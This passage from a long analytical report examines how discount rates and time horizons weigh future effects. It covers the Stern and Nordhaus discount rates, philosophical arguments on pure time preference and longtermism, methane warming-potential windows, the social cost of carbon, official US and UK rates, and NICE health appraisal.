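| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 | 90 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 23 |

Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's discount rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. This difference is much of the reason Stern called for rapid cuts in emissions and Nordhaus for gradual ones.

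Only about a third of the gap between the two rates comes from δ. If Nordhaus had not discounted wellbeing at all, his rate would still have been 4 per cent, which reduces the 100 to 2. The argument about whether later people matter less is therefore a smaller part of the climate dispute than its prominence in philosophy suggests.

### Richer descendants

Growth is a good reason to discount money that will go to people richer than us. The reason is stronger the higher η is, where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus treated a high η as a sign of strong aversion to inequality between generations. Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor replied that a high η also applies to inequality within a generation. If one person has five times as much as another and η is 3, an extra dollar is worth 125 times as much to the poorer one. A transfer from the richer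 person to the poorer one would then do good even if 99 per cent of the money were lost. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus favoured huge transfers to today's poor. Their question tests whether his views are consistent, but it doesn't show which value of η is right, since someone could accept both a high η and the transfers.

Parfit objected that averages conceal differences between people. Some of those alive in 2126 will be poorer than we are, and it seems wrong to count their losses for less because they have rich contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries should bear the burden. Wealthy Victorians would have had to give up a great deal to help today's poor, whereas today's billionaires could make the same sacrifice and remain richer than any Victorian. This answer is reasonable for harms that money can repair later, provided the rich of 2126 do help,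 but it fails for harms that money can't repair, such as a drowned coastline or an extinct species.

Tarsney concludes in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that over long periods the date is at best a poor proxy for how rich people will be. If growth turned negative, the growth term in the discount rate would change sign, and later dollars would count for more. An analyst who knows which people will bear a loss does better to estimate those people's wealth directly.

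### Effects that may never arrive

Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent is the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct and includes nothing for time as such. Even strict opponents of pure time preference accept a reduction for risk. According to *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that we should care equally about all times but could still prefer a more certain good to a less certain one. Reducing a benefit's weight by the chance that it never arrives is a way of applying this equal concern.

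Parfit wanted planners to include the risk in expected costs and benefits, not in the discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek regard this as largely a matter of terminology, but they add that only background risk, which the decision cannot alter, belongs in the rate. Suppose a programme would permanently halve a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent. Humanity's expected survival would rise from about 1,000 years to about 2,000, and an analyst who kept δ at 0.1 per cent would miss the programme's main benefit.

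The hazard may also change over time. If it were 0.1 per cent a year for a century and then zero, the weight on wellbeing would fall to about 0.9 and stay there. So the hazard justifies only as much discounting as the evidence about danger supports, which may be very little.

### When nobody knows the right rate

Suppose a planner thinks that 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be the right rate. She might split the difference and use 3.45 per cent, which makes $1,000 in 100 years worth $34 today. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that she should average the discounted values instead. Here is the calculation for a benefit of $1,000:

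| Years ahead | Worth at 1.4% | Worth at 5.5% | Average | Single rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $986 | $948 | $967 | 3.4% |
| 50 | $499 | $69 | $284 | 2.6% |
| 100 | $249 | $5 | $127 | 2.1% |
| 200 | $62 | $0.02 | $31 | 1.8% |

As with the two people who averaged their weights in the previous section, the higher rate soon has little effect on the average, and the effective rate falls towards 1.4 per cent. Some governments have adopted declining official discount rates partly for this reason.

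The result depends on what the planner averages. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $4 at the lower rate and $211 at the higher. The average is about $108, equivalent to growth of 4.8 per cent a year. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that if the planner averages these future values, the effective rate rises with time. He and Weitzman later agreed that once a planner allows for how much an extra dollar is worth in each case, the long-run rate should decline towards its lowest possible value.

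Averaging is not an independent reason to discount, because if every candidate rate is zero, so is the average. It can also limit discounting. Someone who gives even a 10 per cent chance to the view that later wellbeing counts in full will never get an average weight below 0.1. This assumes that she can compare the moral views on one scale, and the calculation sets that scale by giving the present a weight of 1 under each view. If she gave year 100 a weight of 1 under each view instead, the view that discounts most steeply would dominate comparisons with the present. It is not obvious which scale is right when the disagreement is about ethics, and markets cannot settle the question.

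### Is lateness itself a reason?

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou likewise blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". Ramsey may have been less sure in private. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he says that the end of the world has almost no present value at compound discount.

The usual argument for caring equally about every part of one's own life is that the person who makes a sacrifice is later compensated for it. Someone who endures the dentist today has better teeth later. This argument does not apply to sacrifices for later generations, because the people who make them will be dead when the benefits arrive. The case for giving generations equal weight therefore has to rest on impartiality. The philosopher Simon Caney compares a person's date of birth to race or gender, which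 do not affect how much anyone's interests matter.

Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen both compare time with space. They ask why a stranger's death should matter less for each year between us when hardly anyone thinks it matters less for each mile. Cowen also objects that discounting depends on a view of time that relativity has disproved. A fast enough space traveller could return to Earth after a century there, having aged only a few years. To discount an injury she suffers when she lands, we would have to choose between her clock and Earth's, and a discount rate gives no basis for choosing.

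*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends the minority view, starting from a thought experiment. A woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 residents of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 residents of a different town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000.

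Any discount rate above about 0.26 per cent a year gives that answer. Stern's extinction hazard is too low to do so, since it reduces the 6,000 only to about 5,600. Weak imagination doesn't seem to explain the answer either. Lloyd points out that we can stipulate that the two towns are alike in every way, and it is hard to believe that anyone pictures 5,000 strangers today much more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers later. But people may still find it hard to set aside the possibility that the second missile will fail to fire or that someone will disarm it first.

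Survey answers about discounting vary with the question. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick, in which 64 per cent of respondents judged a death from pollution in 100 years to be as bad as one next year. Given a choice between saving 300 people in this generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80 per cent chose the even spread. However, when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a century to match one that saves 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 per cent. Frederick suspected that being offered such a trade leads people to think they ought to discount. Lloyd thinks the study supports his side on balance, though he warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single survey.

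He also answers the 64 per cent. His claim is about duties, and a person can think two deaths equally bad while having a stronger duty to prevent one of them, as parents do with their own children. If he is right, we may sometimes be obliged to help nearer people first, but a measure of how good an action's effects are should still count a later death in full.

### Special duties to people near us in time

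To explain why nearness in time would strengthen a duty, Lloyd begins with everything that a person's actions could still physically affect. This region excludes the past and any place too distant for light to reach in time. The woman in the bunker shares nearly all of her region with the people who will be in the first town in five days. She shares less with the residents of the second town, because by then seventy more years of events will be beyond anyone's influence. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same events is a relationship like friendship or shared nationality, which many philosophers think can create special duties.

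This lets him answer the comparison with space. If two people need rescuing at the same future moment in different places, the rescuer's region overlaps equally with both of theirs. The argument supports discounting for time but not for distance, at least for the duty to save lives. But it applies only between moral agents, so it gives no reason to discount the suffering of animals in later centuries.

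Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that people gain special claims on each other from burdens they could have shared. Everyone alive now could have owned slaves, and would then have owed them reparations. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that it would be absurd if this mere possibility gave people now alive a stronger claim on each other, perhaps even one that outweighs real debts to the descendants of slaves. The objection seems right, because two strangers born in the same year may have neither the history nor the common project that friends and compatriots usually share.

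Mogensen suggests instead that humanity as a whole may owe more to its children than to its remote descendants. But he acknowledges that the strength of the obligation would then depend on distance in the family tree rather than distance in time.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an argument about the distribution of care. They imagine injured miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a one-way tunnel from A to B. Rescuers in A can help people in either shaft, but rescuers in B can help only people in B. If every rescuer treated all the injured alike, the injured in B would receive more help, so rescuers in A should give some priority to A. Time resembles the tunnel because later people can receive help from us and from their own contemporaries, while people alive now can receive it only from us.

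This argument is better than the one from overlapping regions, but it depends on later people being able to help. If only the present generation can prevent a harm, as with human extinction in the next few decades, the reason for favouring the present disappears. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that their view probably does not weaken the case for reducing such risks.

### A discount that stops falling

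Lloyd rejects a constant rate of pure time preference. At 1 per cent a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now, and he thinks no distance in time could justify that. He therefore proposes a weight that falls at first, as our special duty to people near us in time fades, and then levels off above zero because we owe a general duty to everyone.

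As the previous section showed, such weights are inconsistent over time. Lloyd accepts this and offers an analogy. A man wants to endow a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, but knows that he will outlive her and marry a cancer researcher. He has a reason now to stop his later self from redirecting the money, even though his later self will have a good reason to redirect it. The analogy makes it plausible that one person's duties can change over time, but it is less reassuring for a government that needs its successors to maintain a dyke.

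The choice between causes can then depend on where the weight levels off. Lloyd takes the lowest published cost estimate for preventing extinction from biotechnology, $0.10 per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years. On that estimate, $3,500 adds 500 lives in expectation, almost all of them very distant, while the same sum given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life soon. Lloyd finds it plausible that the weight levels off somewhat below 1/500, in which case the malaria charity is the better choice.

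The highest estimate from the same source is $100 per year of life. At that price, $3,500 buys only half a life, and the bednets are the better choice without any discount. If the money could secure a million distant lives, the weight would have to level off below one in a million for the bednets to remain the better choice. Lloyd could accept that, but not a weight below one in a billion, given what he says about saving a billion people. So his view does not rule out giving priority to the far future, and his result depends as much on the cost estimates as on the ethics.

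### Is a hard cut-off easier to defend?

A bounded horizon has one moral advantage over a discount rate, since it treats everyone within the horizon equally. With a hundred-year horizon, an injury to a child in fifty years counts as much as the same injury today. A bounded horizon is therefore the better rule for someone who worries mainly about fairness between people now alive and their grandchildren.

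A bounded horizon gives no weight to effects on anyone after it ends. Suppose that in 2026 a planner could save a billion lives in 2101 by an action that costs nothing and has no other effects. If her horizon ends in 2100, she has no reason to take it. A planner who discounts at 5 per cent a year would take it, because she would value it as much as saving about 26 million lives in 2026.

The reasons for discounting all support reducing the weight of later effects gradually, rather than ignoring effects after a certain date. Wealth, accumulated danger and distance in the family tree all increase gradually. Even the view that only people now alive matter implies a gradual decline, because those people will die at different times. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that someone who held this view should discount at the background death rate, about 0.8 per cent a year in 2021. A cut-off would be justified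 if we knew when the world would end, but nobody knows that.

A cut-off, then, is harder to defend than a discount as a claim about who matters. A planner may also stop counting because she cannot tell what happens later, but that is a claim about her knowledge. In practice the difference between a cut-off and a discount can be slight, since discounting also gives almost no weight to benefits that come late enough.

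### A dictatorship of the present

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky made this similarity exact in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996). She calls a rule a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream of wellbeing above another, there is some date after which no change to either stream could alter the ranking. The definition assumes that wellbeing in each period stays within fixed limits.

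Under a bounded horizon, nothing after the cut-off date can change which of two options ranks higher. Geometric discounting also produces such a date. Suppose wellbeing can range from 0 to 100 each year, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and one option is ahead by a discounted total of 1 after 300 years. The later years have so little combined weight that they could not reverse the ranking, even if wellbeing in every one of them were 0 under that option and 100 under the other. A narrower lead or a lower discount rate would make the date later, but there would always be one.

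Chichilnisky illustrates the point with the world's yearly output, claiming that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, output 200 years from now is worth only a few hundred thousand dollars today, about what one would invest in a flat. That figure is far too low. Discounting at 5 per cent for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so an output of $30 trillion, roughly the figure for the mid-1990s, would still be worth $1.7 billion. Its present value would fall to a few hundred thousand dollars only if the output were nearly 380 years away. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which holds at any positive rate.

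Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship*, disputes the label "dictatorship" for discounting. A cut-off sets a single date for all comparisons, after which effects cannot change which option ranks higher. With discounting, that date depends on how close the options are. If wellbeing has no limits, discounting might have no such date, because a large enough benefit could make up for any weight above zero, however small, whereas a cut-off would still ignore that benefit.

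Chichilnisky also rules out a dictatorship of the future, in which no finite number of generations can affect the ranking. Judging streams by their long-run average breaks this rule, because any finite number of miserable centuries at the start would leave the average unchanged. She instead combines a discounted sum with a separate term for the long run. Suppose option A gives 10 a year for 200 years and nothing afterwards, and option B gives 5 a year for ever. At 3 per cent, the discounted yearly averages are almost 10 for A and 5 for B, while the long-run levels are 0 and 5. B ranks higher if the long-run term has at least half the weight.

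Other rules pass both tests. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* describes a family of such rules that give weight to the present generation's wellbeing only if the future is better off.

A rule that combines a discounted sum with a long-run term can pass the tests and still give almost no weight to a terrible millennium that begins in year 300 and ends in complete recovery. The millennium barely changes the discounted sum, and it doesn't affect the long-run term, which depends only on where the stream finally settles. The rule would therefore accept the millennium in exchange for a small benefit today. Someone who objects to discounting because of the people it neglects should object to this as well.

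### The price of rejecting longtermism on moral grounds

Some critics hold that longtermism would be false however many future people we could help. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, asks what these critics would have to believe and grants them three assumptions: we can always benefit everyone alive today with certainty, any attempt to improve the far future has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and success would change which people are born. He argues that even then, it is hard to deny that some possible gamble on the far future would be better than some sure benefit to the present.

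In his simplest useful case, which leaves out the risk, Ann is alive now and the others are possible future people. A life at level 0 is decent, a life at level 1 is excellent, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Better future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

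The better future and the rearranged outcome each contain two excellent lives and one decent one, so if it makes no difference who has which life, the two outcomes are equally good. The rearranged outcome has the same people as the better present, but Ben is better off in it and nobody is worse off, so it is the better of the two. If these comparisons can be chained, as comparisons of height can, the better future is better than the better present.

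A critic could insist that Ann's life is not interchangeable with a future person's. Wilkinson therefore shows that he needs only the weaker assumption that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable. If helping the future were never better than helping the present, three suitably chosen outcomes would form a circle in which each is at least as good as the next, so all three would have to be equally good. But he can then make one person in one of them better off without harming anyone, which breaks the tie and contradicts the critic's claim.

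The risk can be brought back in small steps, starting from an improvement to the future that is certain to happen and better than the benefit to the present. Each step lowers the probability by one in a million and makes the improvement vastly larger. If every step is a good exchange, then repeating it until the probability is 1 in 1,000 still leaves a prospect better than the benefit to the present. A critic who wants to stop partway has to say that at some point no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a loss of one in a million in probability. Wilkinson calls this timidity and finds it absurd. But many people feel uneasy about gambles with small chances of enormous benefits, so some critics may think this is the least bad place to stop.

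Another of his arguments does not depend on the risk-free case. He assumes that events our choice cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, should not change how we rank our options. Otherwise, an altruist might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. Together with the interchangeability of lives and two weak principles about what makes outcomes and gambles better, this assumption also leads to longtermism in principle.

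These results have different implications for the two methods. A discounter rejects the principle that outcomes are equally good if they contain the same people with the same wellbeing, because she thinks it is worse if those lives occur later. But she can still accept longtermism in principle. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a benefit in 200 years is better than a sure benefit today if the later benefit is more than about 17 million times as large. If there is no limit to how large benefits can be, then for any future date, some gamble on a benefit at that date will be worth taking.

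A cut-off rules out every gamble on the years beyond it, but it also gives no weight to improving someone's life after that point, even when nobody else loses anything. Wilkinson suspects that rejecting longtermism on purely moral grounds always has more serious drawbacks than accepting it, and advises critics to argue from the facts instead. His results do not show that anyone has ever faced a choice with the necessary stakes and probabilities.

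## How do climate and health assessments choose a horizon and a rate?

Governments have to choose time horizons and discount rates before philosophers agree on how much later effects matter. A climate treaty needs an exchange rate between greenhouse gases, and a health service has to decide this year which vaccines to buy. Officials have sometimes chosen horizons and rates simply for convenience, and economists have later worked out what some of those choices imply about the weight given to the future.

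### Methane over 20 years and over 100

A kilogram of methane traps far more heat than a kilogram of carbon dioxide while it is in the air, but it lasts only about 12 years on average, whereas some of the carbon dioxide will still be there in several centuries. Climate scientists compare the two gases using the global warming potential. They imagine releasing a kilogram of each today, add up the extra energy each traps until a cut-off year, and divide methane's total by carbon dioxide's.

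Tol et al. (2012) describe this bounded-horizon criterion as a measure of climate damage with a finite horizon and a discount rate of zero. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the energy the gases trap and that their background concentrations stay constant.

The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, gave these values for methane in its 2021 assessment:

| Source of the methane | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
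|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 82.5 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| Other sources, such as cattle | 79.7 | 27.0 | 7.2 |

The 20-year values are uncertain by about ±26 and the 100-year values by about ±11, but the choice of window matters more. Suppose a country can prevent the emission of either one tonne of methane from a gas field or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the methane counts as 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the country should prevent the methane emission. Over 100 years, it counts as 29.8 tonnes, so the country should cut the carbon dioxide instead.

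Methane matters less relative to carbon dioxide over a longer window because the total heat trapped by carbon dioxide grows more. In the IPCC's supplementary tables, a 20-year window includes 79 per cent of the heat methane traps over 500 years, but only 8 per cent of the heat carbon dioxide traps. Lengthening the window from 20 to 100 years raises methane's total by a quarter and nearly quadruples carbon dioxide's.

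The 100-year horizon became standard under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, suggest this may be partly because 100 years was the middle of the three horizons in the IPCC's first report. The IPCC later acknowledged that there is no scientific reason to prefer 100 years to other horizons, and its 2021 assessment does not recommend a particular measure.

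The horizon slides because the window opens when the gas is released. A 100-year window for a tonne released in 2050 runs to 2150. If the window instead closed on a fixed date, such as the year a temperature target applies, methane would count for more and more as that date approached. Sarofim and Giordano note that using a fixed date may be the best way to meet the target in that year, but not in later years.

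Global warming potential also measures the effect of a single release of gas, whereas a herd of cattle emits methane for decades. If the herd's emissions stay constant, new methane mostly replaces methane that has broken down, and temperatures rise little further. The IPCC reports that the 100-year value overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, but understates the effect of a new source over its first 20 years by a factor of four to five. Changing the horizon would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

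### Which discount rate matches a 100-year window?

Sarofim and Giordano looked for the discount rate that would give the same exchange rate between methane and carbon dioxide as a given window. They used simple climate equations to model adding 28.3 million tonnes of methane to the atmosphere in 2011 and, separately, the same mass of carbon dioxide. For each gas, they calculated the change in concentration, then the trapped energy, the warming and the damage. They assumed that damage rises with the square of the warming and in proportion to the size of the world economy. They then discounted the damage in every year up to 2500, divided methane's total by carbon dioxide's, and found the undiscounted window that produces the same ratio.

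The 100-year window corresponds to a discount rate of 3.3 per cent. Across 972 combinations of assumptions about the climate, emissions, damage and economic growth, the middle half of the results lay between 2.7 and 4.1 per cent. The 20-year window corresponds to a rate of 12.6 per cent, with the middle half of the results between 11.1 and 14.6 per cent. Conversely, a rate of 3 per cent corresponds to a window of 118 years, and a rate of 7 per cent to one of 38 years.

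Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, derived the link between time horizon and discount rate differently, without assuming, as some earlier work had, that damage rises linearly with temperature. They matched a 100-year horizon to a rate of about 3 per cent and a 20-year horizon to 7 per cent or more. The two teams agree closely on the rate for 100 years. They also agree that a 20-year horizon implies a high rate, but differ on how high it is.

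Under the rough conversion given earlier in this report, one divided by the rate, a century corresponds to 1 per cent. Most of the gap between that and 3 per cent comes from economic growth. In Sarofim and Giordano's main calculation, damage grows with an economy that expands by about 2.5 per cent a year this century, and a discount rate has to offset that growth before it reduces the weight of later warming. When they held the economy constant, the 100-year window matched a rate of only 1.2 per cent. The claim that the treaty's window implies 3 per cent therefore depends on a forecast of growth over several centuries.

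The match is also specific to methane. Nitrous oxide stays in the air for about a century, and discounting the damage at 3 per cent gives it a higher value, relative to carbon dioxide, than any window does. A window and a rate that give one gas the same value can give another gas different values, because the match depends on how each gas's effects are spread over time.

Skeptical Science's *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2*, a commentary on a climate website, argues against the 20-year window because it implies a discount rate of about 12 per cent, and almost no policy uses a rate that high. At that rate, harm in 100 years counts about one eighty-thousandth as much as the same harm today. However, some advocates of the short window want to slow warming quickly before it triggers irreversible changes, which doesn't require them to think that later people matter less. Sarofim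 and Giordano tested a related concern by adding damage that depends on how fast the planet warms. In their lowest-emissions scenario, this cut the window that matches a 3 per cent rate from 94 years to 54. Concern about the speed of warming can therefore justify a window well short of a century, but their test does not support one as short as 20 years.

### The social cost of carbon

Governments that want to compare a cut in emissions with its cost need to value the cut in money. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate the warming and damage that the extra gas causes, then discount the damage, much as Sarofim and Giordano do to calculate their totals. They also have to choose a year in which to end the model, so the estimate depends on both the discount rate and the end year.

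A made-up stream shows how the two interact. Suppose a quantity of carbon dioxide does $1 of damage this year, and the damage grows by 1.5 per cent a year as the economy grows. Its present value, in dollars, is roughly:

| Discount rate | Model stops after 100 years | Model stops after 300 years | Model never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79 | 155 | 200 |
| 3% | 52 | 66 | 67 |
| 5% | 28 | 29 | 29 |

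In a 300-year model, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 per cent multiplies the damage estimate by more than five. Running the model for ever instead of for 300 years adds about 1 per cent to the estimate at a 3 per cent rate, but 29 per cent at a 2 per cent rate. If the discount rate were 1.5 per cent, the same as the rate at which damage grows, the two would cancel out. Each further century would then add another $100, and the estimate would depend on where the model stopped.

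In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its models to 2300 and estimated the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with an initial discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 with 2 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent. Lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the estimate.

The end year has mattered much less at these rates. Sarofim and Giordano counted damage from carbon dioxide only up to 2500, and calculated that at a 3 per cent rate, 90 per cent of the discounted total comes in the first 157 years and 95 per cent in the first 189. At 2 per cent, it takes 287 years to reach 95 per cent, so a model running from 2011 to 2300 would miss about a twentieth of the total. When they stopped their own analysis after 150 years, the implied rate for the 100-year window stayed at 3.3 per cent, but stopping after 100 years lowered it to 2.6 per cent.

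For carbon dioxide, the choice of end year matters little at discount rates of 3 per cent or more, but it matters a lot at rates near the growth rate of the damage. This is a problem for people who favour low rates out of concern for later generations, because the lower the rate, the more of the estimate comes from years for which nobody can say much about the economy, the climate or how the two interact.

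### Official rates in 2026

The US Office of Management and Budget sets discount rates for federal agencies in Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers public spending. Both changed in 2023 and have since changed back.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires agencies to show results at both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate is for rules that mainly affect what people consume, and the higher one is for rules that mainly affect how businesses use capital. The 2023 version replaced both with 2 per cent. It also let the rate fall for distant effects, from 2 per cent for effects up to 2079 to 1.1 per cent for those from 2164 to 2172, according to a summary hosted by the American Economic Association.

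The government rescinded that version of Circular A-4 in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 version (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). In April 2025, the budget office's director also replaced the 2023 version of Circular A-94 with the 1992 version, which has a default discount rate of 7 per cent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

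These changes make a great difference to long-term projects. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at 2 per cent, $52,000 at 3 per cent and $1,150 at 7 per cent. The change already affects the EPA's software. In *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, describes the agency's instruction to staff to use the older rates. The 2003 circular does recognise that effects on future generations raise special ethical questions, and Sarofim and Giordano give climate change as a prime example of a case that could justify a rate below 3 per cent.

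The budget office also publishes much lower rates, which agencies may use for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, or how to reach a given goal at the lowest cost. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) lists rates after inflation of 1.1 per cent for three-year projects, rising to 2.0 per cent for projects of 20 years or more. The memo excludes regulations and the benefit-cost analysis of public investment, so the lower rates are not a change of policy for those analyses.

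An assessment with an unlimited horizon can still give little weight to the distant future if its discount rate is high. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* uses a rate of 7 per cent to track the total cost of regulation under a 2025 executive order. In its example, a one-off cost of $200 million is treated as equal to $14 million a year for ever. At 7 per cent, the first ten years or so of a constant, endless stream make up half its value.

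Cordes, who had reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office, thought the old 7 per cent rate was too high. But he thought the draft's proposed default of 1.7 per cent was too precise and perhaps too low, because it relied on interest rates from years when central banks were holding them down. He suggested about 3 per cent, with 2 per cent and 4 or 5 per cent as alternatives. He also warned that the shape of a schedule of declining rates depends heavily on what analysts assume about uncertainty in future rates.

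The UK government derives its standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent from the Ramsey formula instead of from market returns. Cordes breaks the rate down into 1.5 per cent for time preference and 2 per cent for growth, assuming that extra consumption loses value in proportion to income. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, splits the 1.5 per cent into 0.5 per cent for pure time preference and 1 per cent for catastrophes and similar risks. That 1 per cent is ten times the extinction risk that Stern assumed, though it covers a wider range of disasters.

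The Green Book's rate falls to 3 per cent after 30 years, 2.5 per cent after 75 and 2 per cent after 125, with further steps down to 1 per cent after 300. Under this schedule, a benefit of £1 million a century from now is worth about £51,000 today, almost the same as at a constant 3 per cent. British and American analysts may therefore nearly agree on the present value of effects in 2126, if the Americans use the lower of their two rates.

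### Horizons in health assessment

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health.

NICE's manual requires a horizon long enough to include all the important differences in costs or outcomes between the treatments being compared, but sets no fixed number of years. For a drug that prevents deaths, this usually means the patients' whole lifetimes, while a few weeks may be enough for two creams that clear up the same rash equally well. The analyst then discounts both costs and QALYs, normally at 3.5 per cent a year.

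Few clinical trials last more than several years, so a model has to estimate outcomes for most of a lifetime horizon. NICE's manual suggests trying different assumptions about whether the treatment's benefit stops after the trial, continues unchanged or gradually fades. This is more transparent than ending the analysis with the trial, which gives the same answer as assuming that all later differences are zero.

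NICE's discount rate is harder to defend. It applies the same 3.5 per cent to health as to money, although 2 percentage points of that rate allow for people becoming richer, which is no reason to discount wellbeing. The Green Book therefore removes those 2 points and discounts health at 1.5 per cent. NICE allows 1.5 per cent, for both costs and health, only when a treatment is for people who would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and has benefits that are likely to last for a very long time.

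One argument for a common rate resembles the earlier example of the agent that always waits. The economists Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out in 1983 that if health has a lower discount rate than costs, a programme appears better value the longer a health service delays it. Suppose a treatment costs £25,000 and gains one QALY. After a year's delay, the cost has a present value of £24,155 at 3.5 per cent and the health gain is worth 0.985 QALYs at 1.5 per cent, so the cost per QALY falls to about £24,500. Each further year of delay lowers it again, so the service would never start the treatment. The argument assumes that delay doesn't make the treatment less effective. Somebody with cancer can't wait, so the argument is a weaker reason for a common rate than it appears.

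### A vaccine that pays off late

Prevention depends more on the horizon than most treatments do, because the costs come first. Suppose that vaccinating 1,000 twelve-year-olds against a virus that causes cancer costs £100,000 this year. In each year from 20 to 59, the programme prevents illness worth half a QALY and saves £1,000 in treatment. The health service will pay up to £25,000 per QALY. (The figures are invented, but vaccines against the human papillomavirus have this general pattern.)

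| Years counted | Cost per QALY at 3.5% | Cost per QALY at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No QALYs gained | No QALYs gained |
| 30 | £40,700 | £24,400 |
| 40 | £24,200 | £12,800 |
| 59 | £16,000 | £6,900 |

With a 15-year horizon, the vaccine is a pure loss at any discount rate, because its benefits begin only after the horizon ends. At NICE's usual rate, the service should reject the vaccine if it counts 30 years and buy it if it counts 40 or more. At 1.5 per cent, 30 years is just long enough to justify buying it.

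Using the full horizon doesn't guarantee approval either. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the cost over all 59 years is about £27,500 per QALY, which is too high for approval. A short horizon can also make a treatment look better than it is. If a drug relieves pain at once but damages the kidneys 20 years later, a ten-year analysis will include only the relief.

### What does each field gain by using both?

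A health analyst can often choose the horizon on factual grounds and use the discount rate to set how much later health counts. Once the last patient has died, there are no more differences in the patients' health to count, so a longer horizon doesn't change the result, which makes the cut-off easy to test. But this works only because the analysis covers just the patients and leaves out the kind of later effects that made the bednets hard to judge.

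Climate economists have no such natural stopping point. If the discount rate is well above the growth rate of damage, they can stop the model in 2300 without losing much. But the final price then reflects both a judgement about later generations and a limit on what the model can calculate, and a reader can't tell from the price alone how much each contributed. Publishing the estimate for two or three end years, as well as for several discount rates, would show this and take little extra work.

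Global warming potential avoids discounting. Negotiators can calculate it without agreeing on how fast the economy will grow over the next few centuries or how much harm each degree of warming does. For a treaty among nearly 200 governments, that simplicity may matter more than an accurate measure of damage. But the choice of time horizon still favours some policies over others, and a government can choose one that supports its preference for cutting methane first or leaving it until later.

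## How quickly do an action's effects fade or become unpredictable?

If every action's effects eventually ended, as they do in most health assessments, a long enough horizon would include them all, and nobody would have to decide how much weight to give people who live later. People often defend short horizons by saying that long-run effects "wash out", which can mean three different things.

By 2226, the effects of the bednet donor's gift may have died out, leaving the world exactly as good as it would have been without it. Or the gift may have made the world very different, though nobody today can foresee whether it will be better. Or she may have some reason to expect an improvement, but the chance of a large one is so small that its expected value is negligible compared with the life she saves now.

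If the effects die out before the cut-off, the donor misses nothing by using one. If they last but nobody can foresee them, a cut-off leaves out real effects. She can safely ignore those effects only if the good and bad possibilities balance or their expected value is negligible, and to know that it is negligible, she has to compare their probabilities with their sizes.

### Ripples on a pond

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an action's effects die out. He thought that as time passes, events depend more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever we had chosen, and that the choice itself makes only slight differences, spread over a wide area, which seldom matter much. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences shrink towards zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves calls this the "ripples on a pond" postulate and rejects it.

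She objects that some children are conceived only because someone paused to help the old woman across the road. These children make different choices throughout their lives from the ones other children would have made, and many of these differences matter more than the help itself. They also delay other people and have children of their own, so the number of people who owe their existence to the pause grows with each generation. Ripples in a pond shrink because the stone's fixed amount of energy spreads out and dissipates, but the people affected by the pause have energy and plans of their own, so its effects have no such limit.

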